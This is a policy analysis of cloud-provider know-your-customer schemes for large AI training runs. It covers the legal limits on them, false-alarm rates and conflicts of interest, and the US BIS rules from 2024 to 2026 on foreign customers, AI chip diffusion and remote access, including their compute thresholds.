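Even without customer data, usage records reveal something about a developer's business, and a government that can demand them may later demand more. Heim and colleagues take this risk seriously, noting that in 2022 the US government used surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. To reduce it, they would limit the scheme to a small number of large companies, which have weaker privacy rights than individuals, and providers could report only when they had reason to suspect a violation. For customers in allied countries, a US provider could report to the customer's own government.

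US law seems to let the government collect usage figures from cloud providers but to limit searches of customers' encrypted files. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), a student article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, distinguishes usage figures from the contents of files. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, probably does not protect usage figures, because customers give them to the provider in ordinary business. Courts have long treated the phone numbers a person dials the same way. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their data so that the provider cannot read it, and Lu argues that those customers can reasonably expect privacy. A provider that searched their files on government orders could count as the government's agent, and the constitutional limits on searches would then apply to it.

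Lu also sees problems under the First Amendment, which protects companies from being forced to speak. A duty to report facts, such as the size of a training run, would probably survive. A duty to judge whether a customer's model could help criminals is legally riskier because it requires an opinion. She thinks courts would probably strike down a general order to build decryption tools because writing code can be a form of speech. This argument is weaker, since courts distinguish expressive code from purely functional code. The best-known dispute over this question, between Apple and the FBI in 2016, ended without a ruling.

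So a government can lawfully demand largely the same information that a provider can easily collect. This is also the least helpful information for judging whether a model is dangerous, and Lu accepts that a scheme limited to it will be less useful.

### Customers who move abroad

Strict rules in one country could send customers, and eventually data centers, to another. Both proposals acknowledge this risk and call for international coordination, perhaps through a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) includes the same ideas in its recommendations for an AI safety treaty. Heim and colleagues also consider a "club" of countries that would sell advanced chips only to places with adequate oversight. Other countries would have a reason to join only while the US and its allies lead in chips,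 and the restrictions could hurt the US chip industry.

Few governments could run such a scheme alone. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) counted the cloud regions, or groups of nearby data centers, of six large US and Chinese providers in October 2023. Only nine of the 187 regions offered H100s, then Nvidia's best chip, and eight of those were in the US. The count left out custom chips and is now three years old. It still suggests that when Egan and Heim made their proposal, customers had few places to go to avoid such a scheme and the US had far more power to act than any other country, though both points weaken as more large data centers are built abroad.

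### False alarms

A classifier that is right 95% of the time can still be wrong about most of the jobs it flags. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are training runs that the law covers, and its classifier misjudges 5% of the covered runs and 5% of the other jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the covered runs and about 50 other jobs, so roughly five out of six flags would be false.

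Heim and colleagues accept that even a 5% error rate may be too high when alarms are reported to a regulator. They suggest ignoring all but the largest jobs, asking customers to declare what they are running, and following up on unclear cases before reporting anything. This would greatly reduce false alarms. If the size limit left only 50 jobs, including the same 10 training runs, the classifier would raise about two.

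Customers may also try to disguise what they are doing. Heim and colleagues expect disguise to waste computing power. When a training run costs tens of millions of dollars, that waste is a deterrent, though more for commercial developers than for government-backed ones. Ansari does not yet consider classification reliable against customers who try to evade it.

### Burdens that favor large companies

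Compliance costs weigh most on small companies, so a scheme that relies on the cloud market being concentrated could make it more so. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022, but they expect a much lighter burden for cloud providers, because the threshold would exempt nearly all customers and the providers affected would be rich. Heim and colleagues add that a public agency could develop standards and free tools for smaller providers.

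This argument is convincing for AI developers, since anyone who can pay for a training run of that size can handle the paperwork. It is also fairly convincing for the biggest challengers among cloud providers, such as CoreWeave, which can afford a compliance department. The cost would be a greater burden for a newcomer with a single large cluster.

### Providers that build or fund the AI they oversee

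A cloud company that owns an AI lab, or a stake in one, gains directly when that lab makes rapid progress, whereas a bank has little reason to help a customer launder money if the fine exceeds the profit. Heim and colleagues recognize that such cloud companies have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They would treat a company's internal use of computing like a customer's, and would add outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences for the providers. They also raise the possibility of using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships.

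These remedies are sensible, but they change the proposal, because if inspectors have to check the provider, the government can no longer leave most of the work to it. The problem is also large. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI business, which belong to companies with their own large stocks of chips, accounted for about half of the computing that Epoch AI attributed to five leading developers at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic fit the proposal better, but only where they rent from companies that hold no stake in them.

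Outside auditors could do some of the checking. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) says that within about a year the US could introduce audits of how much computing cloud providers supply to each customer. It rates such audits as moderately effective and fairly intrusive.

### From training to everyday use

Both original proposals focus on training. Since then, developers have found that a finished model often performs better when it uses more computing to work on each answer, so a threshold based only on training computing misses part of a system's capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud providers also track very large uses of finished models and report those that are neither authorized nor made by a trusted party. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the same companies host both training and the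 use of finished models, and could in principle apply the same customer checks to both.

Monitoring the use of finished models is harder to defend than monitoring large training runs, because such runs are few and stand out, while millions of people use finished models every day. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions whether monitoring at that scale would be legal or commercially viable, and whether dangerous use would be heavy enough for a provider to notice. *Beyond Training* reports the argument that efficient open-weight models, which anyone can download, make control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete because people can run them almost anywhere.

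### Does the proposal need three dominant firms?

The argument depends very little on Amazon, Microsoft and Google receiving 61% of cloud spending. A know-your-customer (KYC) scheme could work as well with fifteen providers as with three, as long as it covered all of them. Covering only the three would leave out about 45% of the world's AI computing power, and a customer whom Google refused could go to Oracle or CoreWeave. A law would therefore work better if it specified a cluster size instead of listing companies. Because the three supply so many developers, their dominance is convenient for regulators, but it also causes the conflicts of interest that weaken the scheme.

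The number of companies with very large clusters matters more, because a developer could split a training run among several of them to stay below the threshold at each. Heim and colleagues answer that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is just above what today's models use, a developer would need more than ten providers to hide its next model this way. But a developer whose training run is only slightly over the threshold needs just two. Providers would have to compare records to detect the split, and competition law may restrict that. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance on what providers may share, and cryptographic methods that identify customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their customer lists.

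The number of companies that count as large depends on the threshold, and the 10^26 figure has quickly become dated. The 50,000 H100s in the example are about 6% of what CoreWeave alone owned at the end of 2025. OpenAI's site in Abilene, about ten times as powerful as the cluster in the example, could do the same work in six days. A threshold of 10^27 would require about 500,000 H100s for 60 days. At the end of 2025, at least seven companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave and xAI) owned that much computing power, though not necessarily in one place. All seven are American, which matters more to a US regulator than their shares of the cloud market.

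Raising the threshold as the industry grows would keep the scheme small, but better training methods steadily reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. A model that needs 10^27 operations today may need far fewer in a few years, and Egan and Heim acknowledge that the threshold might then have to fall. A lower threshold would cover more customers and providers, including smaller ones, for whom the checks are a heavier burden.

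## US rules that put duties on cloud providers

Since January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, has proposed or issued three rules that would make cloud companies responsible for who uses their computers. The first, a proposal, would require them to check the identity of foreign customers. The second, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have let approved cloud companies build abroad within set limits. Only the third is in force. Since 19 November 2026, it has restricted renting AI chips to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

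### The 2024 proposal to check foreign customers

The first rule began as a measure against hackers. Foreign attackers rent servers from US companies, use them for theft or spying, and move to new ones before investigators catch up. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS). President Biden's Order 14110 of October 2023 expanded the task to cover AI.

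BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two orders in one proposed regulation. It covered every US company that sells IaaS, including US resellers. Such a company would have to:

- verify the identity of its foreign customers and keep records on them;
- make its foreign resellers do the same, and stop supplying any that failed to report foreign training of large AI models;
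- report to the Commerce Department when it knew that a deal could let a foreign customer train a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks;
- restrict or close accounts if the department took "special measures" against a country where abuse was common, or against a person with a record of it.

The identity checks had no minimum size, so they would have applied to a foreigner renting one small server as well as to an AI developer. The reports on training had a very high threshold. Until the department set its own technical conditions, Order 14110 covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, on a cluster rated at 10^20 operations per second or more. Reaching that speed takes about 50,000 Nvidia H100s running 8-bit operations.

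The proposal rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Civil fines under the act can reach $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Deliberate violations can bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison.

BIS heard objections to the identity checks in 2021, when 21 commenters responded to an early outline. Most said the checks would burden providers, which typically asked new customers for little more than an email address and a payment method. Some expected skilled attackers to get around the checks. Others warned that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to providers outside the US. BIS responded by letting providers adapt their checks to their size and risks. A provider could also apply for an exemption by showing that it followed good security practices against abuse.

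These objections are stronger against the identity checks, the broadest duty in the 2024 proposal, than against the reports on AI training. Checks work least well on small rentals, because a hacker needs only one cheap server for a few days and can use a stolen identity to get it. A customer renting 50,000 AI chips is much easier to investigate, which is why Egan and Heim wanted their know-your-customer scheme to exempt almost everyone else.

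President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This removed the basis for the reports on AI training and for the order's provisions on foreign resellers. Order 13984 remained in force, so the Commerce Department could still require identity checks and take special measures. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out five days before that change of president. It extended licensing of advanced AI chips to the whole world and added a control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models.

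The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Companies in 18 allied and partner countries could receive advanced chips under a license exception, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, remained closed to these exports. Most countries, including India, Switzerland and Poland, were in the middle tier. Buyers there generally needed a license, and each country had a cap of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027.

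TPP is the measure of computing power in US chip controls. It multiplies a chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 at its 8-bit speed, that gives:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

A country's cap was therefore about 50,000 H100s over three years.

For certain transactions, allied buyers also had to certify that they would not transfer chips, or provide access to them as IaaS, outside the favored countries, according to a summary on JD Supra, a website for legal analysis. For shipments totaling more than 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first chip was shipped.

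Cloud companies from the US and some allied countries could avoid much of this licensing. After a single approval from BIS, a company could build data centers in most of the world without a license for each. In return, the company had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the US and the 18 favored countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. A US company also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the US.

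These limits were percentages of a company's own computing power, so the largest companies could place the most chips in a middle-tier country. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. With approval, it could have put 350,000 of them in one such country, seven times the cap for all of that country's ordinary buyers combined. CoreWeave, with 850,000, could have put about 60,000 there.

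BIS had reasonable grounds for relying on such companies. It could have inspected a few large firms more easily than hundreds of foreign buyers, and a firm that broke the conditions would have risked losing an approval worth billions of dollars. Most of the computing would also have stayed in countries the US trusted. But a middle-tier country that wanted more AI computing would have had to get much of it from a handful of foreign companies, mainly American ones. The rule would have strengthened the largest cloud providers abroad while UK and EU regulators were investigating their market power.

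Chipmakers stood to lose sales in the capped countries, although the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) accepted that export controls are "an important tool for safeguarding national security". Several governments protested. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

The replacement took 18 months. BIS sent a draft to the White House for review in February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), but withdrew it in March. The law firm Miller & Chevalier notes that BIS planned to formally rescind the Diffusion Rule by the end of the 2026 fiscal year, in September. BIS did so in November, as part of the new rule on remote access.

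The rescission removed the approvals for cloud companies and the control on model weights. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the new rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept the older system's exception for companies that need chips in order to manufacture them, as well as the worldwide reach of US controls over foreign-made chips that depend on US technology.

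### The rule on remote access

For years BIS did not treat renting out a computer as exporting it. It took that position in a 2009 advisory opinion and confirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This position left open the rental gap that Egan and Heim described in 2023.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of that gap by controlling the chips that data centers buy. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or transfers them abroad, needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that gives certain companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. A Singapore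 subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. BIS decides each application individually.

"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking questions. Data centers and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people or companies in the listed countries. This requirement is the part of the rule most like a know-your-customer scheme.

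The duty continues after the chips are sold. If a data center in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents chips totaling more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, its operator needs a license for the change of use, even if the chips are in a foreign-made server.

Computing power counts together across "linked data centers", which are sites with network connections that let them share resources, balance work and copy data as if they were one. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s at each of two sites, each site supplies 6.3 million TPP, well below the threshold. But if the sites are linked, the total is 12.7 million and the operator needs a license.

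Data centers that already supplied this much computing to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions", meaning they could lose access to new chips.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on social media, which BIS considers a smaller threat to national security. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) adds that the customer must use the computing only for this purpose and that there are reporting requirements. The exemption may be the hardest part of the rule to check, because a provider cannot easily tell a recommender system from another AI model without looking at the customer's work.

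The rule also appears not to cover data centers inside the US. It applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, and BIS describes its target as "overseas data centers". The identity checks proposed in 2024 would have applied to a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia, but they never took effect.

### How low the threshold is

Dividing the threshold by the TPP of one H100 gives its size in chips:

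12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 760 H100s

At 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second, so they would need more than ten years to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in Order 14110. The new rule therefore covers far smaller customers than the order, which was aimed at the largest training runs.

| Rule | Threshold | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
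| Order 14110, reports on foreign training | 10^26 operations on a cluster rated at 10^20 per second | 50,000 |
| Diffusion Rule, cap for a middle-tier country | 790 million TPP over three years | 50,000 |
| Diffusion Rule, certificate to BIS before shipping to an ally | 253 million TPP | 16,000 |
| November 2026 rule | 12 million TPP | 760 |

A low threshold makes sense if the aim is to hold back Chinese AI in general. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which have the same TPP as H100s. That cluster was 2.7 times the new threshold. A customer just below the threshold could do the same amount of computing in about five months, so the rule slows such projects but doesn't prevent them.

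It also makes it harder to hide a large training run by splitting it between providers. A developer would need more than 65 separate data centers to assemble 50,000 H100s in groups of fewer than 760, and connecting them to train one model could turn them into linked data centers. Running finished models is easier to split up, because small clusters can serve users independently. That may be one reason the research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers could move training to China and run their models abroad, a view reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

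A low threshold means that many more providers have to comply. Small cloud companies can obtain clusters of 760 H100s, which are less than a thousandth the size of what CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025. But TPP measures capacity, so a provider only has to count the chips a customer can use. It does not need to estimate how heavily the chips were used or add up months of operations.

### Five more countries, and an exclusion for US companies

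The November rule also requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent to these countries will end up elsewhere. It threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

Companies that are headquartered in the US or have a US ultimate parent do not need this license, as long as the exporter reports the shipments every month. Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without waiting for BIS, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply and may not get the chips. The exclusion helps Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as well as US challengers such as Oracle and CoreWeave. The rule on remote access still applies to all of them, so Microsoft would need a license to rent more than 12 million TPP in Malaysia to a Chinese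 company.

BIS is again favoring US cloud companies abroad, as it did under the Diffusion Rule. That rule limited how much of their computing the companies could put in each country and required approval in advance, while the new approach relies on monthly reports.

### Early reactions and the bill in Congress

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never before seen BIS issue a rule it did not write. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the government put the rule into force without first asking for comments. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, four weeks before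 existing data centers need their licenses.

Lawyers are most concerned about the rule's statements on the legal status of earlier data center projects that served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable". Operators that relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 may now face questions about business they believed was legal. The firm also expects the threshold and the method of adding up computing across sites to be important subjects for comments.

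According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. SemiAnalysis also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, compared with the 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity that OpenAI disclosed. The rule covers renting chips abroad, so it does not affect the chips in China. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures but has not specified any.

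Other rules leave part of the checking to Chinese companies. In January 2026 the US set conditions for selling H200-class chips, a step above the H100, to China. One condition, published in the Federal Register, requires the buyer to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. A Chinese buyer has much less reason to cooperate with BIS than a US cloud company does, and BIS has fewer ways to check its compliance.

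The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS a firmer legal basis for regulating cloud services. It would let BIS control remote access to a chip even when the chip does not move or change hands. The House passed one version in September 2024, which lapsed at the end of that Congress, and another in January 2026. The Senate does not appear to have passed the bill. Without it, BIS has to rely on controlling the chips that go into foreign data centers, and it has much less power over an operator that already has all the chips it needs.
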